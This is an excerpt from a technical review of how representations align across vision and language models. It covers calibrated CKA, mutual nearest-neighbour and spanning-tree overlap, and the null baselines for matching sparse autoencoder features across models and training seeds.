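| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 | 204 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 | 204 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 | 48 |
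| RV coefficient | 0.92 | 0.31 | 48 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 204 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 204 |

The 48 pairs combine the 12 language models with only four sizes of DINOv2, because shuffling takes a lot of computation for the Procrustes distance. The RV coefficient is the same score as linear CKA, so their rows differ because of the choice of vision models. This difference suggests how much the other figures might change with a different selection.

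The correlation of 0.45 is positive but imprecise, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models. With 12 independent points, the 95% interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with either no trend in calibrated CKA or a fairly strong one.

The fall from 0.65 to −0.01 in the row for debiased CKA is hard to explain. Even before calibration, this measure's chance scores average zero, and a formula in Shi and colleagues' paper implies that their standard deviation on 1,024 inputs is only about 0.0014. Calibration should therefore change the score by a few hundredths at most, even allowing for the search over layers. When Shi and colleagues calibrated debiased CKA in four families of language models, its trends moved by 0.06 or less. Chance levels are therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

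Gröger and colleagues concluded from the contrast between the two groups of scores that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. They present it as a weaker, more precise form of the Platonic hypothesis.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how close the neighbours are, by computing CKA with Gaussian kernels of different widths. A narrow kernel counts only very close inputs. At the narrowest width, 0.1, raw CKA was near 1, but calibrated CKA was near 0 and not significant for most model pairs. They took this as evidence that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

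That kernel is probably too narrow to test this. Koepke and colleagues report that a picture and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 have an average cosine similarity of 0.80 on the 1,024 inputs. For rows of unit length, that is a squared distance of 0.40, which the kernel turns into a closeness of exp(−0.40/0.02), or about two billionths. The table of closeness then has ones on the diagonal and practically zeros elsewhere. Any two such tables match almost perfectly under every pairing, so the raw score is near 1 and calibration reduces it to 0. With a width of 0.5, the same neighbour has a closeness of 0.45, and CKA did detect alignment, although the score stopped rising for the largest models.

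Gröger and colleagues also tested video, using 1,024 clips and four sizes of the video model VideoMAE, all fine-tuned to recognise actions. Calibrated CKA again showed no trend with model size. mKNN showed a trend with language-model size only for the two larger video models. They suggest that the smaller video models limit the alignment however good the language model is.

Similarity has no natural scale, so the re-test reports only whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence and does not claim to prove it. It also requires the inputs to be exchangeable, which matters here because Wikipedia pictures fall into natural groups such as buildings, maps and portraits.

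### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

You et al. object that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once. mKNN is local and records only which inputs are neighbours, while CKA covers all the inputs and also depends on numerical similarities. If the trend persists under mKNN but not under CKA, either difference could be responsible.

They therefore built a score that covers all the inputs but records only which ones are linked. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input to every other, directly or through intermediate inputs. One builds the tree as follows:

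1. List all pairs of inputs from the closest to the most distant.
2. Go down the list and link a pair if no chain of existing links connects its two inputs yet.
3. Stop when every input is connected, which takes n − 1 links.

If T_X and T_Y are the sets of links for the two tables, the overlap is

$$s_T(X,Y)=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

In the example with four pictures, both networks link cat to dog and car to truck. Each tree then needs one more link between an animal and a vehicle. The four possible links are equally long in both networks, so the overlap is 1 if the tie-breaking rule picks the same link in both, and 2/3 if not.

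After shuffling, each link in one tree connects a random pair of inputs. Of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, n − 1 are links in the other tree, so the average overlap by chance is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. Like the chance level of mKNN, this value does not depend on the width of the layers.

After calibration, tree overlap was significant for all of the same 204 pairs and generally rose with the size of the language model. Its rank correlation with mKNN across the pairs was 0.968. You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to structure across the whole dataset.

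Next they added distances to both scores. They divided all distances in each model by that model's 90th percentile, so that the two scales are comparable. A link or neighbour that two models share then counts with the weight

$$w_{ij}=\left(\frac{\min\{\tilde D_X(i,j),\,\tilde D_Y(i,j)\}}{\max\{\tilde D_X(i,j),\,\tilde D_Y(i,j)\}}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where D̃ is the rescaled distance and τ sets the strictness. With a large τ every shared link counts fully, and with a small τ it counts only if the two distances nearly coincide. The table gives the share of the original calibrated score that remained, averaged over the 204 pairs.

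| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | mKNN remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks, so we learn little from the decline alone. The increase with model size also weakened for both scores, which is more informative, and permutation tests within model families supported this result. You et al. concluded that models converge much more on relations among inputs than on distances. They found the same pattern with distances adapted to the local shape of the data, and with 143 pairs of video and language models.

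The two scores differed clearly only at the strictest settings. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of the pairs were still significant for mKNN, compared with 40.2% for tree overlap. This gap may reflect the amount of data more than a difference between local and global structure. With an mKNN of 0.135, two models share about 1,400 neighbour entries on 1,024 inputs. Two trees with an overlap of 0.07 share only about 70 links, so very few of those links will have nearly equal distances.

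The strict settings also need a reference point. At τ = 0.001, a shared neighbour counts fully only if the two models' distances agree to well within a tenth of a percent. Two training runs of the same model might fail that test too.

### Tree overlap mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap

Shi and colleagues question whether tree overlap measures global structure at all. If no two distances are equal, the tree always contains the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, because the tree must connect that input to the rest and this is the shortest link available. These links make up at least half of every tree. The remaining links, which Shi and colleagues call bridges, join the groups that the nearest-neighbour links leave separate. In the four-picture example, the links from cat to dog and from car to truck are nearest-neighbour links, and the remaining link is a bridge.

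They measured the proportions on 136 pairs of vision and language models with 2,047 inputs from WIT. Nearest-neighbour links made up 84 to 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The median ratio of tree overlap to mKNN with k = 1 was only 1.20 at the middle layers and 1.32 at the last layers. The two scores therefore rely largely on the same information, which makes the rank correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues found much less surprising.

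The bridges' overlap exceeded the shuffled baseline in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layers. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend at the last layer was 0.57 (p = 0.23 after correction for multiple tests). Vision and language models therefore share more than nearest neighbours, but whether this additional structure converges with scale remains open.

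### Agreement of different strengths

The dispute led Shi and colleagues to order criteria for agreement between models by strength. They call criterion A stronger than criterion B if every pair of models that meets A also meets B. This order is a lattice, so any two criteria have a weakest criterion that implies both, even when neither of the two is stronger than the other.

| What two models agree on | Score that reaches 1 |
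|---|---|
| All distances, up to a common factor | Linear CKA |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA with rank correlation |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | mKNN |
| The links of the spanning tree | Tree overlap |

Agreement in either of the first two rows guarantees agreement in the rows below it. The last two rows do not imply each other, since two models can have the same neighbours but different trees, or the reverse. On this view, the Platonic hypothesis is about the top of the lattice, but its main evidence comes from mKNN, near the bottom.

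The gap between the top two rows shows how CKA can be low even if two models order all distances identically. Shi and colleagues call an increasing function that turns one model's distances into the other's a monotone link. They prove that such a link can arise from the training objective alone. In a simplified setting, two models learn from the same pairs of related inputs, but with different contrastive objectives (which reward a model for placing related inputs close together). If D is the squared distance in one model, the other converges to

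$$D'=2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where t is a setting of the objective called the temperature. With t = 0.1, squared distances of 0.4 and 1.6 become about 1.73 and 2.00. The order is the same, but a fourfold difference has shrunk to about 16%. As the training data grow, the neighbours and trees of the two models come to match exactly, while CKA stays below 1.

The measurements suggest that this is not why mKNN and CKA give different answers for real models. Shi and colleagues first fitted a straight line between the squared distances of a vision model and those of a language model, then allowed any increasing function. The more flexible fit explained only about 0.04% of the discrepancy at one depth and 0.12% at the other (medians over 136 pairs). Real vision and language models evidently order the distances differently.

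### Whether the global trend disappears

Shi and colleagues also doubt that calibration shows that global convergence is absent. The threshold for the maximum over layers rises with the layers' effective dimension and can grow faster with model size than CKA does. They calculated the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA in four families, averaged over the 17 vision models.

| Language models | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
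|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed, reversed or preserved the trend, depending on the model family. The trend remained in Pythia, where raw CKA grew about four times as fast as the threshold per doubling of parameters. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

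The evidence for this alternative also has weaknesses. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, so no trend in them can have an exact p-value below 1/6. A preregistered prediction that calibration would lower the trend in Pythia failed. Shi and colleagues also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign when they calibrated every layer pair before taking the maximum, but it again reversed, to −0.88. Calibrating the maximum is therefore not the only step that can reverse a trend.

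A more basic problem is that even the mKNN trend, which survived calibration, can depend on a minor choice of preprocessing. The original protocol clips extreme activations before scaling each row to unit length. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, after subtracting the average shuffled score, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. The likely reason is that, without clipping, a few units with extreme values dominate the distances between inputs. These results cover only one model family at one depth.

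### Neighbour overlap on larger evaluation sets

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are roughly the closest 1%. In such a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other vehicle. Two models will then share that neighbour even if they represent cars quite differently.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the 1,024 original pairs as queries but searching for their neighbours among a million pairs from WIT, and then among 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of images and text from the web. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. As the collection grew, each model found closer neighbours, but the two models usually found different ones. For example, a vision model might retrieve a car in the same pose, while a language model might retrieve a caption about the same make of car.

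Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models or two image models, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so the drop in overlap between vision and language models is not an automatic result of searching more candidates. When k was always 1% of the collection size, the overlap between vision and language models stayed about constant. The same happened on collections of up to 100,000 captioned videos or sound recordings.

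The trend with language-model quality followed the same pattern. With a million candidates, it disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000. In Gröger and colleagues' analysis of the 1,024 pairs, it was clearest at k = 10 and flatter at k = 100. Better language models therefore agree more with vision models about roughly the nearest 1% of inputs, but the improvement is smaller or absent at much finer and much coarser scales. Koepke and colleagues conclude that language and vision models share only coarse structure, and that the neighbourhoods Gröger and colleagues call local are still coarse.

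Shi and colleagues dispute part of this reading. With k fixed, a larger collection moves the boundary of the neighbourhood closer to each input, so a smaller disagreement about distance is enough to push a neighbour out. The scores 0.135 and 0.008 therefore measure agreement at different scales, and one should not read the drop between them as a loss of similarity. They confirmed the effect on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. With k = 10, each doubling of the set lowered the overlap by these typical amounts:

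- about 33% for a vision model and a language model
- 14% for two vision models
- 1% for two language models of the same design with different random seeds
- 50% for unrelated models, for which the overlap equals the chance level

Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other when k covered the same share of the set.

The objection is correct about how to compare the numbers, and Koepke and colleagues describe the larger collections as a finer test, but their main finding still holds. If vision and language models agreed on fine distances as well as two runs of one language model do, their overlap would barely have changed. The results for pairs of vision models suggest a more moderate conclusion, since even models that are given the same images normally disagree somewhat at fine scales. Studies that compare mKNN across datasets should hold k/n constant.

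### Newer language models and richer captions

The hypothesis can also be tested on models that did not exist in 2024. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models and fitted the trend on the original ones. They then tested how well it predicted the alignment of newer models that surpass Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original study, on at least one benchmark. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. A negative R² means that the trend predicted alignment less accurately than the newer models' average would have. The newer models' alignment with DINOv2 had levelled off.

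The old trend partly continued when quality was measured by next-word prediction (R² = 0.49) or by a test of common sense (R² = 0.30), so the choice of benchmark matters. Keeping the vision model fixed may also limit how high alignment can rise, although alignment levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2.

The short original captions may have limited the scores too, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point it was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA.

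The paper attributes the gap to a few directions of large variance that all the models share. Keeping only the three largest components of each representation gave an RSA of 0.75 between vision and language models, and adding the remaining components lowered it to 0.55. CKA gives most of its weight to the largest components, so it stays high.

Pairing each picture with one caption also favours agreement, because many captions can fit one picture. When Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions per picture or 12 generated pictures per caption, mKNN fell as they added more captions or pictures. They attribute the drop to the score, which cannot distinguish disagreement between models from a difference in how densely the two datasets are filled.

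### Whether shared topics or caption words could explain the overlap

Everyone in this debate finds that neighbour overlap on the 1,024 pairs is far above its shuffled baseline. But shuffling the captions only tests whether pictures and captions are related at all. Overlap could also come from structure already in the data, such as a small number of topics.

Agreement on 14 topics could produce the overlap of about 0.14 observed between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. Suppose the 1,024 inputs fall into 14 equal topics of about 73 inputs each, and both models keep every topic together but arrange its members in unrelated ways. The ten nearest neighbours of an input are then random draws from the 72 others in its topic, so the expected overlap is 10/72 ≈ 0.14. If k is always 1% of the number of inputs, the overlap stays at about 0.14 as the collection grows, as Koepke and colleagues observed.

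Topics alone do not explain all of the measured overlap. With k = 1, the same 14 topics would give an overlap of 1/72 ≈ 0.014, but the measured value was 0.058. With 15 million candidates and k = 10, they would give about 0.00001, but the measured value was 0.008. Some finer agreement must exist, although Koepke and colleagues note that most matches in the largest collections were near-duplicates that their filtering had missed.

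Their ImageNet results also point to agreement within classes. Among photographs of the same class, the RSA between vision and language models was 77–85% of the RSA between two vision models. Computed on class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to these reference values, vision and language models agreed about as well within classes as between them, which does not fit easily with the conclusion that they share only coarse structure.

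Shuffling captions only among pictures of the same class would test the role of topics directly, because any overlap above that baseline would reflect agreement about individual pictures. ImageNet has suitable labels, but the Wikipedia pictures would need labels from a source other than the models being compared.

Even agreement within a class need not come from what a language model has learned. Captions of similar pictures share words, such as "beach" or "sunset", so word counts alone would place them close together. An untrained language model might do nearly as well, because averaging its activations over a caption gives captions with the same words similar rows. Wider random layers usually preserve such distances more accurately, so the overlap between a vision model and untrained language models could rise with model size even though the chance level of mKNN does not depend on width.

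The most informative control would therefore repeat the whole comparison with untrained copies of each language model and with plain word counts, using the same captions, preprocessing and search over layers. If the untrained copies reproduced the overlap and its increase with size, both effects would come from the captions and the architecture. If trained models had a clear advantage that grew with their quality and remained after shuffling within classes, the case for converging neighbourhoods would be much stronger.

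## Matching individual features across models

Scores such as CKA can't support the claim that individual features recur across models, because they don't change when a layer is rotated. Researchers instead pair the features of two models one by one and count the pairs that match well. This matching needs its own null baseline.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much of this work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct one layer's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector of d numbers into a much longer list of m feature activations, nearly all zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of m fixed directions. Each feature therefore has an encoder direction, a decoder direction and a record of the inputs that activate it.

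### Ways to pair features

One can compare two features by correlating their activations over the same text. This works for models of different widths, but both models must split the text into the same tokens. One can also take the cosine similarity between the features' decoder directions. This requires no text, but is only meaningful if both dictionaries describe the same activation space, which usually means two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model.

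Either measure gives a table of similarities between every feature of A and every feature of B. Here is a table for two features on each side:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Four common rules turn such a table into pairs:

- Best match gives each feature of A its most similar feature in B. Both a₁ and a₂ take b₁, with an average similarity of 0.85.
- Mutual nearest neighbours keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match. Only a₁ and b₁ qualify.
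- Greedy matching takes the most similar pair first and removes both features from the pool. After a₁ and b₁ have gone, a₂ has to take b₂ at 0.1.
- The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. It pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for an average of 0.8.

If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, the share of A's features with a match is 100%, 50%, 50% and 100% respectively. Matching methods differ less on real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got essentially the same share from best matches as from the Hungarian algorithm.

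### The best of many random directions

The chance level of a best match follows from a short argument. Take one direction in d dimensions and m random candidates.

1. The cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a variance of 1/d. For large d it is close to normally distributed.
2. The probability that one candidate exceeds a cosine t is therefore roughly e^(−dt²/2).
3. Among m candidates, about m·e^(−dt²/2) exceed t. The best one lies near the value of t for which this number is 1.

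Solving for t gives

$$t_{\text{best}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

For m = 32,768 and d = 768, this is about 0.16, compared with 0.15 from a more exact calculation. It rises to 0.20 in a layer of 512 units and falls to 0.08 with 131,072 candidates in 4,096 dimensions. The number of candidates, m, has little effect because it enters through its logarithm.

A threshold of 0.7 is far above all these values. But the formula assumes that the directions spread evenly over all d dimensions, and real features may occupy fewer. If they all lay in a 30-dimensional subspace, the best match to a given feature among 32,768 random directions in that subspace would typically have a cosine of about 0.67. In 20 dimensions, it would be about 0.77. A fairer null is therefore a random dictionary whose directions have the same covariance as the real ones.

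### Rare and bursty firing

For activation correlations, the number of tokens T replaces d. For features that fire on most tokens, the chance level with m candidates is about √(2 ln m/T), or 0.03 for 30,000 tokens and 32,768 candidates. This estimate does not apply to most SAE features, which fire on very few tokens.

Suppose a feature fires on exactly one of 30,000 tokens, and so does each of 32,768 unrelated candidates. The probability that at least one candidate fires on the same token as the feature is about two thirds, and any candidate that does has a correlation of exactly 1 with it. If the feature and the candidates each fire on three tokens instead, about ten candidates share one token with the feature, and each of those has a correlation of about 0.33. These chance correlations are far above 0.03.

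Features also fire in bursts. A feature for legal language may be active throughout one document and silent in all the others. Suppose there are 100 documents of 300 tokens, and each feature fires on a random half of the tokens in a single document. Two unrelated features have a 1/100 chance of firing in the same document, and if they do, their correlation is about 0.5. In a dictionary of 32,768 such features, about 330 would correlate this strongly with a given feature by chance. The effective sample size here is closer to 100 documents than to 30,000 tokens, as it was for the permutation test on tokens.

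More text reduces chance matches only if it contains more documents. Requiring a minimum number of firings per feature removes the worst chance matches. The best null is to pair one model's activations on each document with the other model's activations on a different document, then repeat the entire search for matches. This preserves each feature's firing rate and its bursts within documents.

### The rotated-basis baseline

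Single units could also agree across two layers because the layers carry the same information, even if the units themselves are not special. To test for this with a rotated basis, one multiplies model B's activations by a random rotation, so that every new unit is a mixture of the old ones, and searches again for the best match to each unit of A. The rotated layer contains the same information and has the same CKA with A, but its axes are no longer B's original ones.

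In the example with four pictures, unit 1 of network A and unit 1 of network B both separate animals from vehicles, and their correlation is 1. Rotating B by 45 degrees lowers the best match to 0.82, so only the difference of 0.18 is evidence that the two networks share a unit and not just the distinction between animals and vehicles.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applied a rotation baseline to five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. Gurnee and colleagues correlated every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they then subtracted the highest correlation with a rotated layer from the highest correlation with the real one. Only 1–5% of neurons counted as universal.

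With that much text, sampling noise is negligible for neurons that fire regularly, but the rotated baseline may not be. If a layer's activity filled 100 equally strong directions, the best match among its 3,072 rotated units would typically correlate at about 0.35 with any given direction in the layer, regardless of the amount of text.

However, the rotated baseline does not account for coincidental matches between unrelated units that fire rarely, because each rotated unit mixes many neurons and fires on almost every token. A study with little text therefore also needs the document shuffle. Rotating the activations before training an SAE is not a useful control either, because the SAE can learn the same features in the rotated space.

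### SAE features across language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) accept that SAEs trained on different models may learn different features, but propose that the matched features lie in similar positions relative to one another. This claim falls between shared geometry and shared features.

They first pair each feature with the feature of the other model whose activations correlate with it most, using 30,000 tokens of web text for the Pythia models and 22,500 for most of the Gemma models. They then filter the pairs:

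- They drop features whose strongest activations fall on punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding.
- They keep a pair only if the two features have at least one token in common among their five strongest.
- They drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and cases in which several features share a partner.

Typically about 20% of the pairs survive. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, for example, 4,796 of 32,768 remained.

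Finally, they compare the decoder directions of the surviving pairs. Each row of the two tables now represents a feature instead of an input, so row 5 holds the direction of one feature in A's table and the direction of its partner in B's. They score the similarity of the tables with SVCCA and RSA. For the null baseline, they pair the same rows at random and recompute the scores, usually 100 times.

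The SVCCA score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004. The comparison of these larger models used only ten random pairings, at a single pair of layers, so its p-values could not be lower than 1/11. For the Pythia models and for Gemma-1-2B against Gemma-2-2B, nearly all pairs of layers after layer 0 had p-values of 0.01 or less. Scores were highest in the middle layers.

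They also tested groups of features whose strongest tokens belong to one topic. The table gives the results for Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. Its last column, which is not from their paper, gives the average absolute correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers, √(2/(π(n − 1))).

| Topic | Pairs (n) | SVCCA | Random pairing | Two unrelated lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
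| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last two columns agree almost exactly, as they would if the SVCCA computation compared only one direction per model. With two directions, random pairing would have given about 0.24 for the 24 emotion features, and with more directions it would have given a higher score. If this inference is right, an SVCCA of 0.70 means that the paired features line up along the leading direction of each dictionary, but it gives little information about the rest of the space. RSA, which uses all the directions, was much lower in the same comparison.

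All six scores are still far above their baselines. The one failure in the matching table for Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B is the group of 21 country features, which scored 0.39 against a baseline of 0.17 (p = 0.07). Small groups have high chance levels, so the score of 0.83 for emotions is less impressive relative to the 0.59 for time than it appears.

### What random pairing leaves out

Lan and colleagues search for partners and apply the filters once, then shuffle the features that survive, so the random pairings do not go through the same selection as the real pairs. Their null therefore tests only whether, given these features, it matters which one is paired with which. It does matter, and this is real evidence because they choose partners by their activations and score them by their decoder weights, so the search could not raise the score directly.

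The null cannot measure how many pairs would pass the filters by chance. Two rare features that happen to fire on the same token have a high correlation and, if the top tokens come from similar text, probably also share a top token, so they would pass both filters. Such accidental pairs should lower SVCCA, but they inflate the 20% that a reader might take as the share of universal features. Exchanging documents between the models, then repeating the search, the filters and the score, would measure this effect.

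A second gap is that matching features by word alone may be enough to produce similar geometry. The token filter guarantees that both features in a pair respond to a common word, such as "sad" or "smile", and language models tend to give words with related meanings related directions. One could test this by pairing features at random among those that share a top token. If SVCCA stayed at 0.70, the activation correlations would have added nothing beyond the word match.

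The researchers also adopted the filters partly because filtering raised the scores. In one check on two SAEs for a tiny story-writing model, removing features for periods and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. So the gain depends on which features are removed, but the list of removed features is still a free parameter that the null did not have.

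Selecting features by topic raises the same issue. The researchers compared each topic group with random groups of features of the same size, and every topic passed. For future work, they suggest a harder test that compares a topic group with an equal number of well-correlated pairs from the whole dictionary. Without that test, one can't tell whether emotion features are especially universal or whether well-matched pairs score highly on any topic.

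### SAEs trained on a randomised model

Lan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers find features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, though the features from random transformers tend to be simple, such as ones that respond to a single token. Text itself is sparse, since most words are rare, and an SAE can pick up this sparsity even when the network has learned nothing.

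They therefore trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights and compared them with SAEs on the original model. The copy kept its trained embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. Reconstruction quality was similar, with the SAEs explaining on average 71% of the variance in the random model and 75% in the trained one. On 40,000 tokens, however, only about 1% of feature pairs survived the filters, and SVCCA and RSA scores were very low. They conclude that the similarities between trained models reflect what the models compute and not only the sparsity of text.

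Comparing the 1% with the usual 20% overstates the effect of randomising the weights. The 20% comes from public SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion tokens, whereas these SAEs were trained on 100 million. When both models were trained, SAEs like these kept only about 2–4% of pairs, and about 4.6% when compared with the public ones. Randomising the weights therefore lowers the share of pairs kept from perhaps 3% to 1%.

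The control also pairs a random model with a trained one. Testing whether training made two models' features alike requires training SAEs on two random models and matching their features, for the reason given earlier for whole-layer scores. Two random copies with the same embedding layer would probably share many single-token features. Testing the claim requires knowing how many of their features would match, which is unknown.

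### Seed-to-seed agreement

Even two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model do not find the same features, so we should not expect a perfect match between models. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the sixth MLP (a feed-forward block) of Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. They then matched features between the SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs paired it with the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

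Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for Llama 3 8B with 131,072 features. The cosines fell into a high group and a low group, so the threshold of 0.7 separates them fairly naturally. Random directions in 768 dimensions would reach a cosine of 0.16, so chance can't explain the shared features unless the directions occupy very few dimensions.

With seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. Features that fire very rarely were the least likely to recur, but many unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments inside longer words. A feature's absence from another model's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that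 the other model lacks it, because even a new SAE trained on the same model might miss it.

Agreement also depends on the settings. It fell with larger dictionaries and with more features active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that used the older ReLU activation function and a penalty on total activity agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each input. Earlier work on GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and the ReLU design, found more than 90% agreement.

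Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report far lower agreement. They trained TopK SAEs with several seeds on three models of one to two billion parameters, and on copies of those models pruned by setting some weights to zero. Between 1.1% and 3.9% of features had a mutual nearest neighbour with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

They describe this rule as the most conservative of the three they use, but it can't explain the gap because it compares only decoder directions, while the rule that gave 42% also requires the encoders to agree. The amount of training data is a better explanation, since these SAEs were trained on 1.5 million tokens instead of 8 billion.

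In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched their features against those of an SAE trained on 500 million, using the same double rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the share of features that passed. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets the number of active features per batch.

| Model and SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
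|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The share of matched features depends as much on the cosine threshold as on the training data. For Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK at 50 million tokens, the share is 73% at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the large run. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well while sharing few features.

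Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, an SAE trained on a random part of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof's assumptions include two strong ones, that training reaches the best possible solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the features. Paulo and Belrose say the first assumption fails because the SAE training objective has many local optima.

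A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, suggests that the second may fail too. The features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. If so, two SAEs may learn features that span the same plane but point in different directions within it.

For a study of two models, the useful reference is the match rate between two dictionaries trained on one model with different seeds, using the same dictionary size, data and matching rule. If 20% of features match across models and 40% match across seeds, the cross-model match rate is half of what is achievable. Lan and colleagues' 20% can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42% in this way, because the first comes from activation correlations and token filters and the second from cosine similarities.

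Lan and colleagues ran the seed comparison for their own SAEs on Pythia-70m. Two seeds had an average SVCCA of 0.376 at matching layers, far below the 0.70 between two Gemma models with better-trained SAEs. In this case, SAE quality affected the score more than the difference between the models did.

### Shared starting weights

If two SAEs start from the same random weights, some of their features will match because they moved little from those weights during training. This raises the apparent agreement even if the models share no features.

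Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this explains a reported match between features in neighbouring layers. The shared seed could also have contributed to the similarity that Lan and colleagues found between Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, if both sets of SAEs come from that collection. The effect should be weaker between Gemma models of different widths, because their SAEs can't start from identical directions.

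In the pruning study, Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the original and pruned models. They found that 50–80% of features survived light pruning, compared with a seed-to-seed floor of about 3%. They used seed 0 as the reference throughout, apparently for both SAEs in a pair. Shared starting weights would explain why far more features survived pruning than survived retraining an SAE on the unchanged model with a different seed.

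Shared starting weights would also explain the most surprising result, that rare features survived pruning best. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of its weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones. But a TopK feature learns mainly when it is active, so a rare feature may stay closer to its starting weights. Matching features from seed 0 on the original model with features from seed 1 on the pruned model would distinguish between the two explanations.

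The data-size comparison probably has the same problem. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 features per dictionary, two unrelated runs would almost never produce this. The runs therefore seem to have started from the same weights, so the 29% at 50 million tokens is likely higher than two different seeds would give.

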